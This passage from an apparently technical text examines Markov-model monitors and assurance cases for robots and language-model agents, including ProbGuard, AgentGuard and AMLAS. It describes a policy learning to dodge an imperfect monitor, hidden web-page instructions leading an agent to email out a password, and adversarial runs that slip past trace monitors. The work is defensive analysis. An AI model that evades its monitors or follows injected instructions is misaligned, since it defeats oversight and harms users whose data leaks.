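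Relying on the backup is risky if the monitor is imperfect. A network that loses reward whenever it triggers the monitor can improve its score by becoming safer or by moving into situations that the monitor misses. In the rover simulations, the switching logic had the exact state, so fewer alarms meant fewer dangerous actions. With a real camera, fewer alarms could also mean that the policy has learned to approach obstacles from an angle where the monitor does not detect them. The developers therefore have to measure the miss rate again after retraining, preferably with a sensor that plays no part in the reward.

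## Markov models of language-model agents

The systems in the earlier examples had states that engineers could list or measure, such as a robot's distance from a wall. There is no such list for a language-model agent, which is a program that repeatedly gives a large language model some text, carries out the action the model chooses, such as running a command or opening a web page, and adds the result to the text for the next step. The agent's full state includes all of this text. With 100,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of only 1,000 tokens, so an agent may never be in the same state twice.

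Published risk arguments for frontier (most capable) models rest on judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from claims whose likelihoods are stated in words, such as that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the report itself. By contrast, anyone can recompute a probability from a published Markov chain, although that probability supports a much narrower claim.

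### A Markov chain fitted to an agent's runs

To get a finite model, engineers can reduce each state to a few facts that matter for safety. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) builds a runtime monitor this way. One example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

1. An expert writes yes-or-no predicates, here "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Three predicates give at most eight symbolic states, and the expert rules out impossible states and transitions.
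2. A program records runs of the agent and counts the moves between states. In the example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on at the next step with probability 31/184, or about 17%. The program normally adds 1 to the count of every possible move, so that moves missing from the data do not get a probability of zero.
3. PRISM computes P=? [ G ¬unsafe ] for each state, which is the probability that the agent stays safe from there on.
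4. During operation, the monitor looks up the probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ, so a higher threshold is stricter.

The monitor can halt the agent or re-prompt it. For example, if the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on and the probability of staying safe is 0.86, a monitor with a threshold of θ = 0.9 adds a warning to the language model's prompt. The warning includes the safety rule, the current state and the predicted risk, but the model can still fail to follow it.

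A PRISM query took 430 milliseconds on average, but the household monitor can compute the answers in advance because the chain does not change during operation. With precomputed answers, each check took less than 50 milliseconds for models of up to 32 states.

### Tests in a home and on the road

Wang and Wei tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. The last column below is based on the assumption that no run counts as both unsafe and completed.

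| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | 0% |
| Halts below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 22% |
| Halts below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 38% |
| Halts below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 74% |
| Halts below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 87% |
| Re-prompts below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 38% |

Raising the halting threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes three quarters of the unsafe runs and half of the completed ones. Raising it again to 0.9 halves the number of each that remain. Halting half of the remaining runs at random would have had the same effect, so the 0.9 threshold seems no better than 0.7 at telling unsafe runs from safe ones.

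Re-prompting gives fewer unsafe runs and more completed runs than halting below 0.5, but one run in seven is still unsafe. The fitted chain cannot predict this rate because it describes an agent that receives no warnings, and a warning changes what the agent does next. An assurance case for the monitored agent would therefore have to use the measured rate.

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. Apollo contains no language model, so the tests show that the monitor works with other kinds of controller but are not evidence about language-model agents. Some traffic rules have deadlines. For example, a car has 100 control cycles, or 10 seconds, to stop for a yellow light. Wang and Wei therefore added a countdown to the model's state. The table gives the average time between the monitor's warning and the violation.

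| Scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stopping for a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| 2. Emergency stop at a red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| 3. Avoiding a collision | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| 4. Emergency stop at a red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| 5. Emergency stop at a red light | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| 6. Avoiding a collision | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
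| 7. Stopping in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe run, so the alarm could not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. At θ = 0.3, the only setting without false alarms, the warning time was less than a second in three of the seven scenarios. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about two seconds to stop, even under hard braking. The shortest warning, 0.01 seconds, is much shorter than the 0.1 seconds that one check took in the driving system. The other four warnings, of 6 to 16 seconds, would leave time to act.

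### Thirty runs and the guarantee

Wang and Wei prove that their method gives a "probably approximately correct" guarantee if it has enough data. They set the permitted error in the probability of staying safe to 0.1 and the confidence to 95%. By their analysis, this takes between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs for the driving models and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household models, but they used only 30 per scenario.

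The guarantee therefore does not apply to any of the chains they tested. They acknowledge this and say they wanted to find out whether the monitor is useful with a realistic amount of data. The measured reduction in unsafe runs is evidence that it can be, even if the probabilities are inaccurate. But an assurance case cannot cite the theorem to support a probability estimated from 30 runs.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error when developers estimate the probability of staying safe as the fraction of runs that were safe. Limiting the error to 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 185 runs, the smallest figure in Wang and Wei's analysis. With 30 runs the error can be 0.25, so an estimate of 0.86 is compatible with any true value from 0.61 to 1. With 185 runs, the same estimate would still leave a range from 0.76 to 0.96, which includes the 0.9 threshold. Developers would need a smaller permitted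 error, and many more runs, to tell which side of the threshold the agent is on.

Adding 1 to each count also has a large effect when data is scarce. If the agent has visited a state three times and four moves are possible from it, a move to an unsafe state gets a probability of 1/7 even if the agent has never made it, which is enough to trigger a monitor with θ = 0.9. If all three visits led to the unsafe state, the estimate would be only 4/7.

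Wang and Wei used plain counts for the driving models because this scheme would need too much data. The car stays in the same symbolic state at more than 99.9% of steps, so small errors in the rare transitions can greatly change the result, as they did for the patrolling robot. Plain counts require fewer runs, but they give every unobserved transition a probability of zero, and the guarantee then covers only the property being monitored.

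### Who chooses the states?

ProbGuard's chain stays fixed after deployment. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a tool that updates an MDP while the agent works. The MDP's states are stages of the task, and its actions are the agent's tools. After each update, Storm can recompute properties such as the highest probability of success or the lowest expected number of steps.

Koohestani illustrates AgentGuard with RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs using 14 tools. Its states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". The Markov decision process might show that after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. If the expected number of steps becomes very high, the agent may be stuck in a loop, and the tool can alert a person or stop the run. AgentGuard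 is a proof of concept, and Koohestani does not measure how well its probabilities predict failures.

Developers have to define the states by hand for both tools, and the results seem to depend heavily on these definitions. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reimplemented ProbGuard for customer-service and coding agents, for which no hand-written predicates existed. They used the agent's last action as the state and tried 20 settings on each of five datasets. With the best settings, a failing run received a higher risk score than a passing one 64% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own method reached 82%, but it also uses message lengths and error rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Markov model.

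*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu et al., 2026) replaces the hand-written states with a decision tree. The program records variables such as the number of files written, then looks for the yes-or-no question that best predicts the agent's next tool. Suppose the agent reads a file after 50 of 100 moments and writes one after the other 50. The uncertainty about the next tool is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If asking whether the agent has written any files yet splits the moments into one group with 45 reads and 5 writes and another with 5 reads and 45 writes, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. The program keeps splitting until the reduction in uncertainty is too small, and the final groups become the states of an MDP.

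A tree that predicts the next tool well can still fail to separate harmless calls from harmful ones. For example, an agent may call the same tool to delete a temporary file and to delete the user's only copy of a thesis. The tree puts both cases in one state if no recorded variable distinguishes the files, or if the variable that does so doesn't help predict the next tool.

The design also includes automatic refinement. When the checker finds a path to failure, the program searches the recorded runs for it. If no run contains the path, the program splits a state to remove the path from the model. For instance, if some runs go from A to B to success and others from C to B to failure, the model also contains a path from A through B to failure. Splitting B is right if the outcome depends on whether the agent came from A or C. Otherwise, it removes a real failure path that the recorded runs happened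 not to include. Koohestani and colleagues accept that the method guarantees nothing about unobserved behaviour, and they have not yet implemented the refinement.

In a small test with 1,000 normal runs, generated by randomising file operations, and 1,000 runs with anomalies, the prototype detected unusual run lengths and unusual ratios of reading to writing. It also raised many false alarms about the ratios. The paper attributes these to states that are too coarse, which refinement is meant to fix.

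The prototype's two standard queries compute the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure, which are both best cases. Suppose an agent can commit its code directly, which fails 40% of the time, or run the tests first, which lowers the failure rate to 5%. If it commits directly three times in four, it fails 31% of the time, but the minimum probability of failure is still 5%. A monitor that warns when this minimum exceeds 10% would not give a warning.

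### Exact checking of a language model's choices

Engineers who already have a complete model of the task do not need to fit a Markov chain to recorded runs. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends the COOL-MC tool so that a language model can replace the trained network. For each reachable state, the tool writes a prompt describing the state, sends it to the language model and converts the answer into an action.

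They tested five small open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters or so and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning:

| Failure | Language models | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel | 0 for two models, 1 for three | 0 |
| Walker on a frozen lake falls into the water | 0.96 to 0.98 for four models, 0 for one | 0.18 |
| Stock trader goes bankrupt | 0 for three models, 0.15 for one; one check timed out | 0 |

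The zero on the frozen lake is misleading because that model's policy never reaches the goal. The lake is a four-by-four grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start, at least six moves away, and the policy reaches only four squares. Its ten transitions match those of an agent that always tries to move up from the top row, where the border blocks it and the ice only carries it sideways. As with the robot that never moves, the property should also require the agent to finish the task.

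These models are much weaker than current ones, so the method matters more than the scores. It gives exact results, but only for a policy that uses only the current state and always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The researchers fixed the random seed to make the answers repeatable. If the deployed agent samples its answers, its policy differs from the one they checked. Weighting each action by its probability would solve this, but they could not get those probabilities from the software they used.

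The prompt and the rule for reading the answer are part of the policy too, so developers have to repeat the check after rewording an instruction. For one of the models, the check took 678 seconds for 691 states of the stock market. At that rate, the 27,856 states of the bridge maintenance chain would take almost eight hours, compared with under a minute for the trained network.

### An agent that remembers

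Real agents usually keep a record of earlier steps, which can break the Markov assumption. Suppose the household agent leaves the kitchen with the stove on 100 times. In 80 cases, its text still contains a note that the stove is on, and only 4 of these end unsafely. In the other 20, later messages have pushed the note out of the text, and 10 end unsafely. The predicates are the same with or without the note, so the chain treats all 100 cases as the same state and gives a probability of 0.86 of staying safe.

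Although this average is correct, it differs from the probability of staying safe in any individual run, which is 0.95 if the agent has the note and 0.5 if it does not. A monitor with θ = 0.9 warns the agent all 100 times, and one with θ = 0.8 never does. If the abstraction included a predicate for the note, a monitor with either threshold would warn the agent in exactly the 20 runs where the note is missing. Wang and Wei acknowledge that an abstraction can leave out such dependencies and that their guarantee does not cover the resulting error.

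Recorded runs allow a partial test of the assumption. Cho and colleagues measured the remaining uncertainty about an agent's next action, in bits, when the previous actions are known:

| Dataset | No earlier actions | Last one | Last two | Last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

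If the last action contained everything relevant, the figures would stop falling after the second column. For SWE-agent, knowing one more action removes another quarter of the uncertainty, so a chain whose state is only the last action is too coarse. The rise for Mind2Web must be an estimation error, because extra information cannot increase the true uncertainty.

However, longer histories did not improve the prediction of failures. When Cho and colleagues used the last two actions in their anomaly scores, average accuracy fell slightly, possibly because the longer history leaves fewer observations per state. The test cannot detect long-range memory, such as when an agent reads a password at step 3 and uses it at step 60.

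Developers could add an agent's memory to the model's state, but this is practical only if the memory is very small. A notebook with 20 yes-or-no entries multiplies the number of states by about a million. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with bounded memory produces action sequences that a finite-state machine can describe. If the agent can read and rewrite unlimited memory, some verification questions become undecidable, meaning no program can answer them in every case.

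### Model updates and hostile inputs

Replacing the language model changes the policy, so the old Markov chain may no longer fit the agent. Cho and colleagues compared four language models on the same simulated customer-service tasks. A single diagram of possible steps, built from the runs of all four, covered every model's behaviour, and the diagrams for individual models shared most of their transitions. The tools and instructions therefore seem to determine many of the possible transitions.

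A safety claim also depends on how often each step occurs, and these frequencies carry over less well from one model to another. A failure predictor trained on one model's runs ranked a failing run above a passing one 88% of the time for the same model, but 79% of the time for the others. After an update, developers can probably start from the existing list of states, but they need new counts to estimate the probabilities.

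Continuously updated estimates still have this problem if they keep the old model's counts. Suppose a tool call failed in 90 of 900 uses with the old model and fails 30% of the time with the new one. After 100 uses with the new model, the combined estimate is 120/1,000, or 12%. Starting a new count for each version would give an estimate near 30%, with a wider interval.

A Markov chain fitted to ordinary browsing can understate the risk from an attacker. If one web page in 1,000 contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them half the time, the chain gives a 0.05% risk per page. An attacker who can send the agent to such a page every time succeeds in 50% of attempts.

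The attack may also look normal to the monitor. Reading an email and then sending one is a common sequence, and it looks the same when the first email has tricked the agent into sending out a password. Cho and colleagues' diagrams rejected every random sequence of actions and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones, but the researchers note that an adversarial run can pass if it preserves the usual pairs of consecutive actions. When they deleted a single step from a real run, as happens when an agent skips a confirmation, the diagrams rejected between 61% and 98% of the altered runs, depending on the dataset.

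Developers can represent the attacker's input as a choice in a Markov decision process (MDP) and compute the maximum risk over all inputs. But they rarely know how the agent will respond to an attack that nobody has tried, and if the model allows any response, the maximum risk may be close to 1. A restriction outside the language model can lower that maximum. For example, if the email tool accepts only addresses inside the company, no hidden instruction can make the agent email a password directly to an outsider.

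## The evidence the case must contain and how it is combined

Restricting an agent's email tool lowers the agent's computed risk, but an assurance case can rely on the lower figure only if there is also evidence that the deployed tool refuses to send to outside addresses. Each of the five premises needs evidence of this kind, and much of it has to come from sources other than the model checker.

### Evidence for each premise

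The table lists the evidence, the main defeaters it has to answer and the people best placed to produce it.

| Premise | Evidence needed | Defeaters to answer | Who should produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The checker's number is right | Model file; tool version, algorithm and tolerance; a certificate or a verified solver; state counts from a second tool | Value iteration stopped early; rounding; a bug in the tool | Verification engineers; the assessor reruns the certificate check |
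| 2. The property expresses the hazard | Hazard analysis; each formula traced to its hazard; for each formula, a bad policy that violates it | A missing hazard; the wrong unit of exposure; an average that hides the worst start; a robot that passes by never moving | Safety engineers and people who know the site; a second team repeats the hazard analysis |
| 3. The model contains the deployed policy | Hash of the weights; input encoding, number format and rules for replacing actions; comparison of deployed and modelled actions | Random exploration left on; retraining since the check; rounding that changes an action | Developers; verification engineers repeat the comparison on the deployed hardware |
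| 4. The probabilities fit the environment | Source of each probability; counts, sample sizes and stopping rule; checks for missing variables; full missions kept out of the model | Too little data; states that are too coarse; an unrealistic simulator; perception errors that persist | A test team that did not build the model |
| 5. Operation stays within the model, or a runtime check intervenes | Operating domain; the monitor's miss rate on dangerous cases and its delay; evidence that the backup is safe; rules for updates | Monitor and policy fail together; a late alarm; a backup that needs a dry floor; drift | Monitor engineers and the operator |

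The full missions in the fourth row must be separate from those used to build the model, because a chain fitted by counting reproduces the failure rate of its own data. For the robot that always turns, the model predicts a crash on 0.84% of missions, or about 8 crashes in 1,000 new ones. If the model were right, 15 or more crashes would occur in only about one in 40 such tests, so that many would be a good reason to doubt it. A count of 8 would be weaker evidence for the model than 15 would be against it, since a robot with a crash rate of 1.2% could well produce the same result.

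The last column distinguishes the people who build something from those who test it. In Imrie and colleagues' approach, a separate verification team writes its own plan, which the developers cannot see while they work on the system. Developers who knew the test cases might tune the policy to them, perhaps without meaning to.

### AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process of six stages and 17 activities for producing much of this evidence while developing a learned component. At the end of each stage, the developers write part of the safety argument by filling in a GSN template. Every input and output has a letter, so a reviewer can trace a claim to a particular document. If a later stage reveals a problem, the developers go back to an earlier one.

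The last column shows how Imrie and colleagues adapted the stages to reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Main artefacts | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements (A); descriptions of the environment, system and component (B, C, D); requirements allocated to the component (E) | Unchanged |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements on the learned model (H) and the results of validating them (J) | Requirements cover sequences of actions and overlap with those on the whole system |
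| 3. Data management | Data requirements (L) and their justification (M); data for training, internal tests and verification (N, O, P) | Plans for training, internal tests and verification replace the three data sets |
| 4. Model learning | Development log (U), model (V), internal test results (X) | The log includes the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Results (Z) and log (AA) | Tests aim at dangerous situations; a formal model where possible |
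| 6. Deployment | Operational scenarios (EE), integration test results (FF), log of erroneous behaviour (DD) | The log records sequences of states |

The second stage translates a requirement on the system into one that engineers can test on a network. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. For the network, this means that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that fits. A network that never draws a box would satisfy this requirement, so another requirement must limit how many pedestrians the network misses.

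In the third stage, developers check data for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Imrie and colleagues apply the same four criteria to a simulator that trains a policy. The simulated sensor readings should match those of the deployed system, the physics should be right, training should revisit states where appropriate, and the simulated conditions should cover the operating domain. These checks matter for the fourth premise because engineers often use the same simulator to estimate the model's probabilities.

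An AMLAS argument covers only the learned component. It assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, so a developer who completed all six stages would still have to prove that part of the second premise in the wider safety case. The original guidance also focuses on supervised learning from fixed data, although Hawkins and colleagues expect parts of it to help with reinforcement learning.

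### What standards and regulators ask for

No major standard or regulators' paper on AI safety seems to require probabilistic model checking. The closest candidates are UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles, and a joint paper by three nuclear regulators.

The current third edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Each clause lists points to consider, graded from mandatory to recommended, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add to the lists. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), written by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that UL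 4600 prescribes no particular technology or design approach. The standard requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company as the design team and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in series-production vehicles. Its introduction explains that applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. It therefore concentrates on principles for a project's own assurance argument. The verification clause is mostly organised around testing, including the choice between virtual and physical tests, and model checking doesn't appear in any of its headings. A developer could present the evidence for the first premise under another clause, which covers confidence in software tools. ISO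 leaves hazard analysis to other standards.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in 2024. According to its disclaimer, the paper contains neither requirements nor guidance, so it cannot oblige anyone to use model checking. Abeywickrama and colleagues find that their inspection robot agrees well with the paper, but this is their own assessment, not a regulator's approval.

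The regulators' paper also holds that nobody can yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail inside a larger system. This seems too strong if read literally, since COOL-MC has computed failure probabilities for neural network policies in models with thousands of states. The claim is harder to dispute for real plants, because any such probability depends on how well the model fits the plant. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also doubt that testing alone can give significant assurance of most AI systems. They suggest relying on the surrounding architecture, for instance by having a simple conventional system limit what the AI can output. In a case based on model checking, that would be a shield or a backup controller.

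The analysis has to extend beyond the component, or it can overlook hazards. For example, an AI system might recommend less maintenance on a reactor's turbine plant. More turbine faults would follow, each would shut down the reactor, and the protection systems would have to act more often than their designers intended. A formula about the turbine alone would not cover this hazard.

Since none of these documents prescribes the method, developers who use model checking have to justify it themselves, including the choice of model.

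### Adding risks and confidence levels

Suppose a robot's assurance case contains three measured bounds, each at 95% confidence:

- While conditions match the model, the robot crashes on at most 1% of missions.
- Something outside the model, such as a wet floor, occurs on at most 5% of missions.
- The monitor misses at most 10% of these departures from the model.

The robot therefore operates outside the model undetected on at most 5% × 10% = 0.5% of missions. This multiplication is valid without assuming independence if engineers measured the miss rate on actual departures. In the worst case, every undetected departure ends in a crash, so the total risk is at most 1% + 0.5% = 1.5%. If the two risks overlap, the sum counts some missions twice, so it is still an upper bound.

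This total holds only if the robot is safe whenever the monitor detects a departure. If the backup controller crashed in 2% of those cases, that would add at most 5% × 2% = 0.1 percentage points. Developers who start from a required limit have to reserve part of it for each source of risk. If this robot's limit were 1%, the assurance case would fail even though the model checker's figure alone meets it.

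The confidence levels need a separate calculation. Each of the three bounds has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 15%. All three therefore hold with at least 85% confidence, and the claim becomes "at most 1.5% of missions end in a crash, at 85% confidence". Assuming that the three measurements are independent would raise the confidence only slightly, to 0.95³, or 85.7%.

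Merging the 1.5% and the 15% into one figure would be a mistake, because a wrong bound stays wrong on every mission until someone corrects it. An operator can prepare for occasional crashes with insurance and spare robots, but these do not help much against a crash rate ten times the stated limit.

Raising the confidence often takes fewer additional tests than lowering the risk bound. For 95% confidence overall, each of the three bounds must hold with about 98.3% confidence. If staged tests produce no misses, showing that the miss rate is at most 10% takes 29 departures at 95% confidence and 39 at 98.3%. Showing that it is at most 5% takes 59 departures at 95% confidence.

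### ScenicProver: contracts, proofs and tests

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this bookkeeping for systems with many components. Developers describe the environment in Scenic, a programming language for random scenarios, and write a contract for each component, with an assumption and a guarantee. For a radar, the assumption might be that the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the guarantee that the distance reading is accurate to within 0.1 metres. The contract holds on a run if the guarantee is true or the assumption is false.

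Developers can support a contract in three ways:

- *Proof.* They prove that the contract holds on every run, and the proof assistant Lean checks each step.
- *Tests.* The tool simulates random runs and computes a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds. It fixes the number of runs in advance, so nobody can stop when the results happen to look good.
- *Assumption.* They state a probability, a confidence level and a reason, such as a manufacturer's specification. A probability from PRISM could enter a case this way.

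If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, both hold with probability at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1. This is the earlier sum of risks, written in terms of success. The tool multiplies the confidence levels, which assumes that the evidence for each contract is independent. The evidence may not be independent when one set of simulated runs supports several contracts, but two bounds at 99.9% confidence give 99.8% either way.

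The contracts on the components also have to imply the requirement on the whole system. The tool can establish some steps of this implication automatically, and the developers prove the others in Lean. The output is a tree that leads from the top claim down to each proof, test and assumption, including the number of runs.

In the first study, a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed for wide vehicles and the laser's in clear weather, while the camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the radar and laser readings are accurate to within 0.1 metres, so the middle reading is too, whatever the camera reports. This argument covers about 35% of the simulated conditions, and the tool runs all its tests in the other 65%. The case also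 assumes that full braking works as specified with probability at least 99%.

In the second study, a drone flies along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and approach either surface when it is too far away. It estimates its position by satellite and camera. Proofs and assumed sensor and motor specifications cover the 53% of conditions with good satellite reception and limited wind. The table compares eight hours of simulation with and without the guarantees, leaving out runs that the tool rejected as invalid.

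| Analysis | Simulated runs | Failed | Runs covered by proof | Probability of meeting the top claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, without guarantees | 3,594 | 220 | 0 | at least 91.55% | 99.8% |
| Car, with guarantees | 3,643 | 197 | 1,876 | at least 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone, without guarantees | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | at least 99.61% | 99.9% |
| Drone, with guarantees | 1,738 | 0 | 1,980 | at least 99.81% | 99.9% |

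With no failures in *n* runs, the upper bound on the drone's failure rate at 99.9% confidence is about 6.9/*n*. The guarantees more than double the number of runs that count, from 1,752 to 3,718, which reduces this bound from 0.39% to 0.19%. But the 0.19% figure assumes the specifications always hold. If they failed in 0.4% of the conditions they cover, and the drone failed each time, the improvement would disappear.

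The car's improvement is harder to interpret. A run fails in this study if its distance reading is inaccurate, but many inaccurate readings would never bring the car too close. Both analyses count all inaccurate readings against the top claim, so directly testing whether the car keeps its distance might have given a higher bound than either analysis did.

The car's failure rates are also inconsistent. The rate was 3.6% with the guarantees (197 failures in 5,519 simulated or proved runs) and 6.1% without them, although both analyses are meant to describe the same car in the same conditions. The difference is far too large to be chance. Perhaps the two analyses drew different mixes of conditions, or perhaps the simulated sensors sometimes fall short of their guaranteed accuracy, which would make the proof's assumption false in the simulator itself. A reviewer would have to find the cause before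 accepting the 94.59%, since most of the 3-point improvement comes from the lower failure rate and only about half a point from the larger number of runs.

Vin and colleagues wrote the car's proofs by hand, which took considerable time, while Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. The tool generates each statement from the contracts and Lean checks the proof, so Lean would reject a flawed AI-written proof but would not catch a badly chosen contract. The guarantees also apply to simulated sensors, which add random errors to the true value, and the researchers leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

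### Scoring confidence in the whole argument

Engineers can calculate a confidence level for a miss rate from counts, but they have no counts for a claim like "the hazard analysis is complete". Some researchers still want to score every claim and calculate the confidence in the whole argument from those scores.

One way to combine the evidence is to turn the argument into a Bayesian network, as Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed in 2011. Suppose reviewers are 90% sure that the robot's model is sound. They think the safety claim has a 95% chance of being true if the model is sound and 40% if it is not, which gives 89.5% overall. The robot then passes a test that they would give it a 95% chance of passing if the model is sound and 30% if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, their confidence rises to 96.6% in the model and 93.1% in the claim. Supporters value this method because it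 makes judgements explicit and shows which further evidence would help most, although the 40% and the 30% are guesses.

Belief functions, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, let reviewers assign part of their confidence to "don't know". This separates a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. If two independent pieces of evidence each give 0.7 to "true" and 0.3 to "don't know", combining them leaves 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on "don't know" and raises the belief to 0.91. Independence matters much more here than it did for the three bounds. If one piece is a crash rate from 500 missions and the other is the output of a chain fitted to the same missions, the belief should stay at 0.7.

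A third method, called Baconian, counts how many of the known doubts the developers have eliminated. A developer could improve this score by listing many doubts that are easy to answer. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention all three methods as possible sources for their runtime confidence scores.

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published a review of twelve proposals for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments. Supporters of the proposed methods had mostly relied on examples in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, without controlled experiments or comparisons with past systems. Graydon and Holloway varied those examples and found that the methods could also give implausible answers. They concluded that the methods should be validated before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

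A single confidence score can mislead. If reviewers give four of the five premises 0.99 and the fifth turns out to be false and scores 0, the average is still 0.79, although the argument fails. Multiplying the scores avoids this but penalises detail. An argument with 20 claims at 0.99 each scores 0.82, while the same reasoning spelled out in 100 claims scores 0.37, so developers could raise their score by explaining less.

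The criticism does not show that reviewers' unaided judgement works better. That judgement has rarely been validated either, and a network at least makes their assumptions explicit. The scores seem most useful for comparing options within one case, such as more floor tests or a second hazard analysis, and least useful as a pass mark.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who wrote the *Assurance 2.0* manifesto, give logic priority over scores. The claims at each step should together imply the claim above, as the five premises imply the conclusion about the deployed system. Reviewers reject a step that has a gap, however high its score. They use probabilities to help judge individual pieces of evidence, and can also carry these probabilities up through a sound argument to see where it is weakest.

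Reviewers judge a piece of evidence by how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose they want to know whether the deployed robot turns near obstacles, in which case it crashes in 0.84% of missions, or drives on, in which case it crashes in 3.9%. Ten missions without a crash are only 1.4 times as likely if the robot turns, so they are weak evidence that it does, even if the reviewers were already confident. A hundred missions without a crash are 24 times as likely if it turns, so they are much stronger evidence.

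Bloomfield and Rushby's approach still relies on subjective judgement, since people choose how strong the evidence must be and which remaining doubts are tolerable. But the case for the robot would contain a measured claim of at most 1.5% at 85% confidence, alongside a written entry stating that the hazard analysis may be incomplete, who accepted that doubt, and why.

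## A published case examined: a reinforcement learning vehicle

Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning and illustrated the resulting process, AMLAS-RL, with a vehicle that nobody planned to deploy. The example contains much of the evidence discussed so far, including a probability from PRISM. Its numbers still show how much is needed to support a claim about a learned controller.

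### The vehicle and its requirements

A simulated vehicle with two driven wheels delivers goods to a goal. The area contains one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, and the simulator places everything at random for each mission. The unsafe zones represent any hazard that damages the goods gradually, such as radiation. Three rings of 16 range sensors detect the goal, the zones and the obstacle. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one unit per time step, whatever it does.

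It has to meet three requirements:

- *Goal:* it reaches the goal with energy left on at least 60% of missions.
- *Zones:* it spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The hazard analysis had found that a total of about 20 steps or more could put the goods at substantial risk.
- *Collisions:* it hits the obstacle on at most 10% of missions.

Because the policy controls the whole vehicle, the developers could apply the three requirements unchanged to the learned component. The researchers flagged that the limits on zones and collisions conflict with reaching the goal, so that the developers would expect a trade-off when they designed the reward.

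### Training, tests and results

The developers trained the policy for 500 episodes with the DDPG algorithm. The vehicle earned reward for getting closer to the goal, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The developers then tested the policy on 1,000 random missions.

A separate verification team ran 500 more random missions and 250 that started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also recorded 5,000 missions and used them to estimate the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. Each state specifies the remaining energy, the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and whether the vehicle is travelling outside the zones, inside a zone, at the goal or in a collision. The team analysed the chain with PRISM.

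| | Internal tests | General tests | Targeted tests | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | chain from 5,000 |
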